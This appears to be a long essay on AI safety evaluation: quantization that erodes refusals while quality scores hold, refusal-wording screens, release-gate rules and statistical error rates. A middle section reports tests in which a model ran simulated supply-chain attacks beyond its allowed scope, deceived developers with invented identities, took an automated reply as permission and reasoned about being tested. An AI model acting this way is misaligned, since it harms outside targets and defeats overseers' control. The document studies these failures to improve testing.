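A diagnostic may also measure the right thing over too narrow a range. DiagSafe, the benchmark in *Beyond Binary Labels*, has one set of direct harmful requests and standard jailbreaks, and another that hides harmful aims inside elaborate but innocent-looking writing tasks. On the first set, the 11 models gave unsafe answers to between 2% and 33% of prompts. Their unsafe rates were 1.9 to 8.4 times as high on the second set, and eight models exceeded 40%. A developer who ran only the first set could have passed a model that gives unsafe answers much more often when the same request is framed as a role-play. Models with similar overall results can also differ by topic. Three of the models had overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear topics ranged from 11.6%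 to 26.0%.

A pass applies only to the configuration the evaluator ran. Changing the system prompt, adding a tool or compressing the weights creates a different configuration. Even the number of requests a server processes together can alter some answers.

Finally, the test may be too small to find the failure. If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests, its chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after a clean run:

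$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three in statistics, a model with no failures in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%. This assumes that every planned request ran and received a label. If users sent 100,000 such requests a month, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 harmful answers. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials with no failures.

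The rule assumes that the requests are independent. If the 300 requests are really 30 questions, each reworded ten times, and the model treats all ten versions alike, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 10%. The rule also assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the test, which fits poorly when an attacker keeps rewording a request until something works.

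### Quality and refusals after quantization

Quantization saves memory and money by rounding a model's weights, which developers commonly release at 16 bits each, to fewer bits. At 4 bits, each weight in a small group that shares a scale can take only 16 values. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, which fits on an ordinary laptop's graphics card. The rounding slightly alters the whole network, and nobody can tell from the file which behaviours will change.

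Teams often check a quantized model's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. They assume that if the model's answers are as good as before, it probably still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its largest models have about 7 billion weights, so its results may not carry over to frontier systems.

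Each of the study's 51 rows pairs a model with a numerical format. The rows cover six base models from four families. Six rows are baselines and the other 45 are compressed versions. Of those 45, 34 use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on local machines, at levels from about 8 bits down to about 2. Five use AWQ and six use GPTQ, which both choose 4-bit values that change the model's outputs as little as possible. AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the model's internal signals, while GPTQ offsets each rounding error by adjusting the weights not yet rounded.

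Kadadekar planned 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts for each row. The quality metrics included BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The safety prompts tested refusal, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

The paper defines a hidden-danger row as one where quality stays within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improves, while the refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. A near case allows quality to fall by up to 5 points. Nine rows met the definition, and one was a near case. In the table, formats beginning with Q are GGUF levels, and the digit is the approximate number of bits.

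| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
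| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

A team that looked only at BERTScore would have approved the first row as an improvement. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ rows were hidden dangers. Both 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality test would have caught them. Kadadekar's full protocol, which adds direct safety tests and a check by the judge, rejected 9 of the 11. GGUF did better, with no hidden-danger rows at 4 bits or above, but the protocol rejected one of its six Q4_K_M rows.

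The reported losses are all whole multiples of 1/220, which suggests that Kadadekar scored refusal on 220 prompts per row. If so, the difference between a row and its baseline has a margin of error of up to about 9 points either way. The five losses above 20 points exceed the 10-point cut-off even with that margin. The losses of 11 to 16 points are probably real declines, but the true figure for any one of them could be below the cut-off.

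The choice of judge also matters more for the smaller losses. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the main judge, a Gemma 3 model, on 89.9% of them (kappa 0.873). Kadadekar reports that none of the ten rows changed category as a result. But the Q3_K_S result looks weaker than that suggests, because the losses in the table come from a direct refusal measure that the paper reports separately from the main judge's labels. By the main judge's labels, no row at the Q3_K_S level changed by more than 8.18 points. Both judges are language models, so they could mislabel the same answers.

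A model can do well on quality tests without declining anything, because the tests consist of harmless tasks. This would be true even of a better test than BERTScore. BERTScore may be a poor measure of quality, since it is odd for a small model to improve by 8 points when someone rounds its weights, and a better test might have revealed that something was wrong.

Kadadekar also correlated quality metrics with safety metrics within each model. For all 36 pairs of metrics, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would have the same sign for only about 1 pair in 32. The mixed signs therefore don't establish that quality and safety move in opposite directions in any particular model. They do count against using quality as a proxy for safety,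 because a proxy needs a dependable relationship and the study found none.

### Four internal probes

If quality tests miss the damage, examining the model's internals might reveal it. Kadadekar tried four probes on 17 rows of uncompressed, AWQ and GPTQ versions.

One probe measured how uncertain the model was about the first token (roughly, the first word) of its answer, but the change in uncertainty did not separate dangerous rows from harmless ones. Another examined the "refusal direction", a pattern in the network's internal activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusing. In every quantized row, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, where 1 means identical, even for the Llama model whose refusal rate fell by 68 points. A developer who checked only the refusal direction would have passed that model.

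A probe of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, found almost nothing. The last probe found that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$). This may partly explain why quantization can hurt refusals, but because the difference appeared in dangerous and harmless rows alike, it can't identify the models where that has happened.

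With 17 rows, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Better probes may work, but these four don't justify skipping a test of how the model responds to harmful requests.

### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar had more success with a screen that looks at how a model phrases its refusals. Models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In the damaged rows, the openings became more varied and the refusals grew longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) turns this drift into a score using four features: the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings, and the average length. The index is

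$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$ from the baseline, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study, and $w_i$ is a weight. Features that tracked the loss of refusals more closely get larger weights. A score below 0.10 means low risk and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk. Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ scored 0.43.

The screen classified 23 of the 45 compressed rows as low risk and flagged the other 22 for direct safety testing. It flagged all ten dangerous rows, including the near case, so its sensitivity (the share of dangerous rows it flags) was 10 out of 10. The best single feature flagged nine of the ten dangerous rows.

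Ten cases are too few to establish a sensitivity near 100%. For a perfect score on $n$ cases, the lower end of Wilson's interval reduces to a simple formula:

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{10}{10 + 3.84} = 0.72.$$

The results are thus compatible with a screen that misses 28% of dangerous rows. To see what this would mean for a team that relied on the low-risk label, imagine another 45 rows with the same mix, 10 dangerous and 35 not. At a sensitivity of 0.72, the screen would miss 2.8 of the dangerous rows on average. If it again called 23 of the other 35 low risk, the dangerous share of the low-risk group would be

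$$\frac{2.8}{2.8 + 23} \approx 0.11.$$

About one in nine low-risk rows could therefore be dangerous. The figure also depends on how common dangerous rows are. If half of the new rows were dangerous, the same calculation would give 30%.

Even 0.72 is probably too high a lower bound, because Kadadekar set the weights and cut-offs on the same 45 rows that the screen then sorted. Kadadekar also scored each row using weights and ranges recalculated from the other 44. The results held up, but Kadadekar had still chosen the features and cut-offs using all the data. The ten dangerous rows also come from only five models. If versions of one model tend to fail together, the evidence is closer to five cases than ten. With five, the same formula gives a lower bound of 0.57. Leaving out a whole model at a time would have been a harder and more informative check.

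Kadadekar also tried the index on outside data from a public collection of jailbreak results, although it is meant for comparing versions of a single model. Of 100 requests, the model Llama 2 had refused 79 and the model Vicuna had refused none. The formula returned 0.0, or low risk, because a model that never refuses leaves no refusals to compare. Kadadekar treated the result as insufficient data, but an automatic pipeline that didn't check for this would have cleared a model that refused nothing. A screen needs an explicit rule that missing data leads to more testing.

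### Whether a screen can excuse a system from testing

There is a reasonable case for skipping the full test when a model passes the screen. A team may have dozens of compressed versions to choose from, and testing all of them takes time and money. The screen also provides useful evidence. In Kadadekar's data, 22% of the compressed rows were dangerous, but none of the rows labelled low-risk were. The pessimistic calculation for new rows gives 11%, half the overall rate. Someone who had to choose a model without further testing would be right to prefer one with a low-risk label.

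In this study, though, skipping the 23 low-risk rows would have saved less than $20 at the $0.77 an hour that Kadadekar paid to run the larger models. The safety evaluation took about 35 GPU-hours and the main judge another 15, or roughly one GPU-hour per row. The screen also uses compute, because it requires the model's answers to harmful prompts before it can analyse the refusals. The quality evaluation, supposedly the less expensive substitute, took about 40 GPU-hours.

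The argument from cost is stronger for frontier models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra in an AISI test that requires a model to break into a simulated company network. Evaluators can spend less without skipping a test by ending it once the answer is clear. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

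The main reply to the cost argument is that a false alarm from a screen leads to one more evaluation, whereas a miss puts a model that has lost its refusals in front of users. This supports an asymmetric rule, which Kadadekar also adopts: a team may use a screen to send a system to fuller testing, but not to exempt it from testing. The team can still use the low-risk label to decide which versions to test first or drop from consideration.

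The rule could reasonably change with better evidence. Every release gate has to stop testing at some point, and a well-validated screen could become one of its conditions. The validation would have to be much larger than Kadadekar's. A screen would have to catch 73 out of 73 dangerous systems, in data its designer had not used to build it, to raise the lower bound on its sensitivity to 95%. The developer would also have to state in advance how many misses it would accept.

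### Failures with the safeguards off

Treating a failed diagnostic as a finding about the released product is the opposite mistake, because evaluators often switch safeguards off to see what the model itself will do.

AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In several earlier incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, AI systems attacked real targets outside a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested for the same behaviour. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target depends on. AISI used other language models to simulate the entire environment, so no action reached a real system. AISI also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt without them.

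Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

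AISI's test ran Astra without the classifiers included in the released product, and AISI designed the scenarios to look for a known kind of failure, not to sample ordinary work. The 29.2% result therefore doesn't show how often the released product attacks outsiders. Estimating the product's failure rate even in these scenarios would require knowing how many attacks get past the safeguards, which a test with the classifiers off cannot measure. If the safeguards stopped 95% of attacks, for example, the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 1.5%.

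The result still matters as evidence about the model. It applies wherever the safeguards are missing or fail, for instance if someone steals the weights. AISI also thinks Astra might attempt this behaviour outside a simulation, and suggests that sandboxing (confining the model to an isolated environment) and monitoring may be needed as well.

AISI's finding, published on 28 September, reverses the order of the two models in OpenAI's honeypot tests, where Sol often tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure and Astra never did. Both organisations left the production safeguards off, so those do not explain the difference. The scenarios differed, which may be the whole explanation, but if so, a clean result in one set of scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had cautioned, in a revision dated 9 September, that seeing no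 failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

AISI's next major cyber test, in December 2026, is a good example of how to report the limits of a diagnostic. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the safeguards were off and that the results do not reflect public deployment. Help Net Security lists other conditions that made the attack easier. The network had automated protection but no security team responding to alarms, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also says it may have underestimated the models, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding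 the attack might improve the results. The danger in practice could therefore be lower or higher than the test suggests.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being evaluated, which AISI calls the main limitation of its supply-chain results. A model that suspects an evaluator is watching may behave better than usual, which makes a pass less convincing, or it may decide the targets are fake and attack more freely, which would inflate the failure rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

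Recent figures on how often such suspicions appear in model outputs are hard to interpret. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found statements that the model might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This could mean that Sol detects tests less often, or only that it mentions them less. OpenAI now labels its own measure "verbalized" metagaming, meaning reasoning about grading or monitoring that appears in the chain of thought. It also found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol. As models improve at this, their written reasoning becomes less reliable evidence of what they have detected.

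Experiments that change only the wording of a prompt avoid some of this difficulty. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the same tasks worded as an exam and as ordinary use. The exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters or more and made it less likely to give only the answer when the task required it. Accuracy gains were limited or inconsistent. In a separate comparison, praising caution reduced confident errors, while praising competence made answers shorter and riskier.

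The study used tasks such as arithmetic and fixing code, so it does not measure how test-like wording affects the refusal of dangerous requests. Its results are still a reason to check. A refusal test measures caution to a large extent, so a change in caution that hardly affects a mathematics score could move a refusal rate considerably. An evaluator can run part of the prompt set in both styles and report the difference.

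### What a diagnostic entry should state

A reader can avoid most of these errors if the report gives five pieces of information with each diagnostic: the target, the configuration, the coverage, the known misses and the action that the result permits. DiagSafe, published in October 2026 by researchers at Tencent and Beijing Normal University, supplies nearly everything needed for such an entry. For one of its models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview, the entry could look like this:

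| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether an answer contains harm listed in a rubric written for that prompt. Unsafe rates include 20.1% on suicide and self-harm, and 13.7% on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons |
| Configuration | Released weights on a local server, with no system prompt or safeguards, in non-thinking mode at temperature 0.7; the judge was the model Hy3 |
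| Coverage | 3,489 synthetic prompts under 84 safety labels, in Chinese and English, about 70% of them single-turn and 30% multi-turn |
| Known misses | Agents that use tools, the model's thinking mode, products with safeguards, and rare, new or highly local harms |
| Permitted action | Investigate and retrain the self-harm answers, then test again. The result does not permit release or excuse the model from weapons testing |

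The target should be narrow enough for a reader to know what the judge counted. DiagSafe's rubrics average 4.5 safety items per prompt, each with exemptions for acceptable content such as general explanation. One prompt asked for a warm, humorous account of inhaling gas from cream canisters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the pleasure without enough warning, while MiniMax-M3 also explained how to make the gas and where to get it. A binary label would mark both answers unsafe, but the rubric separates the tone problem from the dangerous instructions, and a developer would fix each differently.

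An entry should also include the judge's rate of agreement with human labels. With the rubrics, the judge, Hy3, agreed with human labels on 95.34% of 236 sampled answers, compared with 87.29% when it used a generic safety prompt. The Wilson interval for the higher figure is 91.8% to 97.4%. Small differences between models could therefore be due to the judge's errors.

Known misses take some effort to find because they include both topics the designers left out and failures they know the test cannot detect. DiagSafe's designers acknowledge that a language model drafted the label descriptions behind the prompts, so the prompts also miss whatever those descriptions overlooked. For a screen, this part of the entry should give the number of dangerous cases in the validation data, the number the screen missed and the lower bound on its sensitivity.

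When researchers report a diagnostic, the part they most often leave readers to work out is what a team may do with the result. Kadadekar's reporting card for RTSI has fields for the model, format, judge and prompts, the change in each feature, the risk band and the result on the calibration data, but none for what a team may do with a low score. The paper's text states clearly that a low score is not a certificate of safety, but people will copy the card into other documents, so the card should also state the restriction, in words such as "low risk: test later, but before release".

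## How should a gate combine many results into one decision?

A release gate rarely depends on a single number. Model M's developer set five conditions, and a larger product may have dozens, covering refusals, jailbreaks, privacy, answer quality, speed and cost. The team has to make one decision even though some results will be good and others bad.

A gate can combine results into a weighted score, in which a good result can make up for a bad one, or it can set mandatory conditions that must all hold. Many gates do both, so readers need to know which results can stop a release and which only contribute to a score. They also need to know what happens when a test doesn't run, because some rules treat a missing result as a good one.

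### Weighted scores and mandatory conditions

A weighted score has the form

$$R = \sum_i w_i m_i,$$

where each $m_i$ is a result rescaled to run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose Model M's team gives five results equal weight and compares the 16-bit model with a 4-bit version.

| Result | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.90 | 0.88 |
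| Answer quality | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Speed | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Cost | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| **Average** | **0.816** | **0.846** |

The average improves even though the model now answers 30% of harmful requests instead of 2%. The weights determine how much of a gain on one metric offsets a loss on another, and here a one-point gain in speed offsets a one-point loss in refusals. If the team raised the weight on refusals above 28%, the 4-bit version would score lower than the original, but a version with a smaller loss in refusals could still pass the gate.

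Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, gives a rule that removes the exchange:

$$\text{Accept}(G) = \left(\bigwedge_k g_k(G)\right) \wedge \big(q(G) \ge \theta\big).$$

$G$ is the release. Each $g_k$ is 1 if the release meets mandatory condition $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\wedge$ means "and". The quality score $q$ has to reach a threshold $\theta$, but it matters only if every mandatory condition holds. If one condition is a refusal rate of at least 97%, the 4-bit Model M fails however fast it is.

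Liu examined packages of research documents produced by AI agents. One package was rated at 100 points despite having no completed dossiers and four known gaps. In another, the report announced 100 points when the underlying record supported 60 points and a failed certificate. Every automated check had passed because each examined one file at a time. Liu proposes that a separate program recompute the decision from the original results and compare it with the published one. This would also be a sensible way to check the summary of a system card. Liu's conditions cover the consistency of a package, not the behaviour of a model, and Liu has not yet tested whether the full scheme catches more errors than existing checks.

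*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives a constructed example that is closer to a safety test. An agent that moderates product reviews has 200 test cases, 20 of which check that it sends reviews containing personal data to a human. After an edit to its prompt, the agent makes fewer needless referrals, and the overall pass rate rises from 91.0% to 93.5%. But it also approves three reviews that contain personal data, which the previous version never did. The case counts in Song's table add up to a pass rate of 95.5% for the new version, not 93.5%, so the overall improvement would be even larger.

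*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the actions that a language model recommends to operators of industrial plants, for instance when a reactor loses cooling. A recommendation that fails any of five mandatory checks gets no overall score and is not ranked. Withholding the score is a good practice for reports too, since a reader who sees "0.91, failed" may remember the score and forget the failure.

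Mandatory conditions can also produce bad decisions. Suppose a new version misses one threshold by a point but resists jailbreaks far better than the version already in service. Rejecting it leaves users with the more dangerous system. A weighted score might pass the new version, but it would also pass the 4-bit Model M. A team can instead write an exception into the gate beforehand, such as allowing a replacement that misses a threshold if it is safer than the current version on every mandatory test. Weights are still useful for choosing among systems that meet all the conditions, because a team can reasonably trade speed against cost.

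### Whether latency can offset safety

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) uses both methods. The harness tests customer-support systems and systems that answer from retrieved documents. It combines workflow success, policy compliance, faithfulness to sources, retrieval, cost and latency into a readiness score, with three sets of weights for different priorities. In the set that prioritizes response time, latency has a weight of 0.30 and policy compliance 0.15. Within that score, latency can therefore offset safety, and a 10-point rise in the latency score makes up for a 20-point fall in policy compliance.

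Policy compliance is the closest thing in the harness to a safety measure, and its rules include a ban on asking customers for passwords. Maiorano made policy compliance a mandatory condition in the automated checks that run before a build can ship, so a build that fails it can't ship even if its readiness score is high.

Maiorano tested this on deliberately damaged prompts. Removing key safety constraints from a customer-support prompt cut policy compliance by 97 points and made the slowest responses 371 milliseconds faster. The gate rejected the change, but a loss that large would probably have lowered the weighted score too.

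A milder change, a prompt that biased how the system routed tickets, shows the difference better. Compliance fell by 8 points, while workflow success rose by 3 points and latency fell by 120 milliseconds. Under the latency-first weights, the lost compliance lowers the overall score by 0.012 and the gain in workflow success raises it by 0.006. If nothing else changed, a rise of 0.02 in the latency score would offset the rest. This version also failed the mandatory condition. With 60 tickets in the test, though, 8 points is only five tickets, which could be chance. Even the baseline prompt produced policy violations on 2 of 60 tickets, so a report on such a gate should state the exact limit.

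The score also handles missing results poorly. The harness takes a weighted average of only the results that a run produced, leaving out any that are missing.

Under the latency-first weights, a system that scores 0.40 on policy compliance and 0.90 on everything else has a readiness of $0.15 \times 0.40 + 0.85 \times 0.90 = 0.825$. If the policy test crashes, readiness rises to 0.90 because only the other metrics count. Maiorano lists missing metrics beside the score, which helps careful readers, but a program that only compared the score with a threshold would be more likely to pass the system after the crash. One planned metric, answer relevance, did come back empty in every run and dropped out of the published scores.

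### Observe, review and block

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, designed their gate to keep missing evidence from counting as a pass. An IT consulting firm uses it to assess systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The consultants give each metric one of three modes:

- *Observe* puts a failure in the report without affecting the decision.
- *Review* sends the case to a person.
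- *Block* stops the release.

Some failures block the release in any mode. This fixed critical set includes leaked personal data or secrets, prompt injection (instructions planted in the input to take over the system), forbidden phrases, missing or mismatched source documents, and badly formatted output. Because the set is fixed, a privacy failure still blocks the release if someone sets that check to "observe" by mistake.

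For each test case, the gate applies four rules in order:

1. A case with no metric results at all is "not evaluable".
2. If a blocking or critical metric failed, the decision is "block".
3. If a review metric failed, the decision is "manual review".
4. In all other cases the decision is "promote".

One blocked case blocks the whole release. If no case is evaluable, the whole run counts as not evaluable. Otherwise, the release goes to manual review if any case needs review or is not evaluable. The system is promoted only if every case qualifies for promotion.

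The first rule covers only cases with no results at all, so the rules don't fully ensure what Zeloni and colleagues call "no implicit pass". If ten metrics should run on a case, and nine pass but the privacy check leaves no result, the rules as written promote the case. The software does record a failure when a safety check times out or a judge returns malformed output. To catch a check that someone forgot to switch on, the gate would also need a list of the metrics each case must have.

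A metric that relies on a model judge cannot block a release until the team has compared the judge with human labels, so it usually starts in review mode. A serious validation uses at least 100 cases. The comparison is needed because a judge's output can be well formed but wrong. On a public benchmark, gpt-4.1-nano returned perfectly formed output but ranked an answer supported by its sources above an unsupported one only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time, ranging from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best dataset.

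For comparing a new version with an old one, the gate adds a statistical test. It treats every pass rate as equally likely before testing, updates on the passes and failures of each version, and calculates

$$\rho = P(p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{old}} - 0.03 \mid \text{data}),$$

the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points lower. By default, the gate blocks when $\rho$ reaches 0.8 and asks for review from 0.5. A stricter profile asks for review from 0.4.

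In simulations, this comparison gave little protection on small test sets. With 20 to 200 cases, the stricter profile still promoted, in 22.2% to 35.1% of runs, a version that was truly 5 points worse. A naive rule, which promotes unless the observed rate falls by more than 3 points, promoted it in 29.3% to 41.8% of runs. The default profile was no real improvement on the naive rule, promoting it in 29.8% to 43.9%. The stricter profile also failed to promote 24% to 49% of versions that had not changed. A safety condition that depended on this comparison alone would be weak, and AGO sensibly never lets the comparison override a block.

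### What a "promote" decision means for safety

Maiorano, who also wrote the readiness harness paper, describes a simpler gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026). The gate evaluated successive builds of a marketing assistant before its first outside launch. It promotes a build if all five results meet their targets, rolls it back (rejects it) if any result is below 70% of its target, and otherwise holds it for a person to examine.

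| Result | Needed to promote | Rolled back below |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 56% |
| Context kept across a conversation | 90% | 63% |
| Evidence cited where required | 80% | 56% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| 95th-percentile latency | under 15 seconds | no figure given |

The gap in the last row matters because lower latency is better. Maiorano's illustrative pseudocode treats a low value as bad for every metric, so copying it literally would roll back a build for responding in under 10.5 seconds. The working gate did not do this, but a written rule should state which direction is good for each metric.

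On safety, "promote" means that the build passed at least 95% of the team's own safety tests in that run. The tests cover prompt injection, attempts to extract personal data and similar attacks on this one assistant. All failures count equally, so leaking a password counts the same as a mild breach of tone. The rule also uses the observed pass rate without a confidence interval. With 40 tests, a build with a true pass rate of 90% would reach 95% about 22% of the time.

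The gate promoted 36 of 38 builds and rolled back two, both because they cited evidence in only half of the cases that needed it. Every build scored between 96% and 100% on safety, and all runs on a test suite of a given size had the same safety score. Removing the safety condition would not have changed any decision. The record contains no example of the condition detecting a worse build, so it can't show whether the condition works.

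A build that is not promoted may still be safe. Maiorano checked 20 test cases the system had marked as failures and found that 16 had failed for being too slow and four for routing or measurement errors. Among 40 cases marked as passes, a model judge rejected nine for faults such as invented product features. The highest latency recorded was 14.6 seconds, and another 0.4 seconds would have held that build with no change in its safety. A report should therefore name the condition that stopped a release, and a safety claim should cite the safety results instead of the overall "promote" decision.

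### A gate that passed without running its checks

A gate can have sound mandatory conditions and still pass a system that it has barely tested. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that did this for about two weeks. Jeon is an independent researcher and has anonymised the system. The gate protected software that looks for faults in sensor data, not a language model, but the same error could easily occur in a safety evaluation.

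On the recorded run, the gate finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass. One part ran neither of its two checks that the detector stays silent when nothing is wrong, and another ran only six of its eight checks. The test environment lacked a database, so every check that needed it ended in an error, and the software marked those checks as unavailable. Because much of the work never happened, the run was fast, which looked like a good sign.

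The first decision rule counted violations among the checks that had produced a result, and the gate passed if there were none. It therefore also passed when there were no results. Under the second rule, the gate passed unless the combined result was "false". When no checks ran, the software returned a marker for "no answer" instead of "false", so the gate passed again. Neither rule compared the number of checks that ran with the number planned.

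Jeon's repair added that comparison. The expected number now comes from the list of defined checks, so it rises when someone adds one. Jeon also gave the gate a third value besides pass and violation, "unable to determine", which stops the release. The next build failed on the same six of eight checks that had been passing for two weeks. Jeon recommends testing any gate with an input on which every check fails to run, because ordinary successful inputs will never expose this fault.

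Gate coverage is the share of planned cases that ran and produced a usable result. It was 0% in one part and 75% in the other. A report should give coverage separately for each condition, because a high overall figure can hide a condition that was never tested. If a gate plans 1,000 cases and gets usable results from all but the ten on biological weapons, overall coverage is still 99%.

Coverage also shows when missing results could change a decision. Suppose Model M needs to decline 97% of 400 harmful requests, but only 380 produce a usable answer and it declines 375 of those. The rate among completed cases is 98.7%. If the model would have complied with all 20 missing requests, the true figure would be

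$$\frac{375}{400} = 93.8\%,$$

and if it would have declined them all, 98.8%. The threshold lies between the two, so the result is "unable to determine". A team could allow a pass when even the worst case meets the threshold, or follow Jeon's stricter rule and accept no shortfall. It should not assume that the missing answers resemble the rest. A request can time out because the model was writing a long and detailed reply, which is more likely when it complies than when it refuses.

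Song treats an unclear verdict as a failure for safety rules but leaves it out of the calculation for quality rules. This difference is reasonable if the report states how many verdicts were left out. Recording "unable to determine" separately from "fail" still helps, even though both stop the release, because an undetermined result calls for repairing the test, while a failure calls for repairing the model.

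Full coverage does not make a test good. After the repair, Jeon's gate still ignored whether each detector found the fault it was supposed to find. Separate work found that one of these detectors was finding its fault by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If that detector had stopped finding the fault, the gate would still have reported a pass.

### Error rates over several tests

Even when every test runs, chance can produce a wrong decision. How often this happens depends on whether the gate requires evidence of safety or only a lack of evidence of harm.

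Suppose release requires five statistical tests, one for each risk. Each test starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe on that risk and rejects the assumption only if the data would be unlikely otherwise, with a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly. The system passes the gate if all five tests reject "unsafe". A system that is unsafe on risk $j$ can get through only if test $j$ makes a mistake, so

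$$P(\text{all five reject}) \le P(\text{test } j \text{ rejects}) \le 0.05.$$

The chance of releasing an unsafe system stays at or below 5% however many tests the team adds, so no correction for multiple testing is needed.

Safe systems bear the cost. If each test has 90% power, meaning that it recognises a safe system 90% of the time, and the tests are independent, a system that is safe on all five risks passes with probability

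$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If a gate requires a system to pass five independent tests, each with 90% power, it would hold back 41% of safe systems. If the tests are not independent, the share of safe systems that passes can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. To pass 90% of safe systems, five independent tests would each need a power of $0.9^{1/5}$, or about 98%, which takes roughly 60% more prompts per test. This is a good reason to keep the list of mandatory conditions short and to make each test large.

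The opposite rule releases a system unless a test finds significant harm. The null hypothesis of each test is now that the system is safe, and power is the chance of detecting harm that exists. The table compares the two rules for five independent tests at the 5% level, where the unsafe system is unsafe on only one risk.

| | 90% power | 30% power |
|---|---|---|
| **Every test must show safety** | | |
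| Unsafe system released | at most 5% | at most 5% |
| Safe system released | 59% | 0.2% |
| **No test may show harm** | | |
| Unsafe system released | 8% | 57% |
| Safe system released | 77% | 77% |

Small tests have low power, so a team that uses them can hardly release anything under the rule that requires evidence of safety, but can release more easily under the rule that looks for harm. For example, if a new version's refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 93%, a test with 400 prompts per version will miss the fall about 4% of the time, and one with 50 prompts per version will miss it about two-thirds of the time. With no prompts, the rule that looks for harm passes every system, as in Jeon's case.

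The rule that tests for harm is still useful for a diagnostic, where a warning leads to further work and nobody treats the absence of a warning as clearance. A release gate should require safety to be shown for any risk serious enough to be a mandatory condition.

The 5% limit applies to a single attempt. If a team submits ten unsafe versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A report should therefore state how many versions the team submitted and whether it repeated any failed test.

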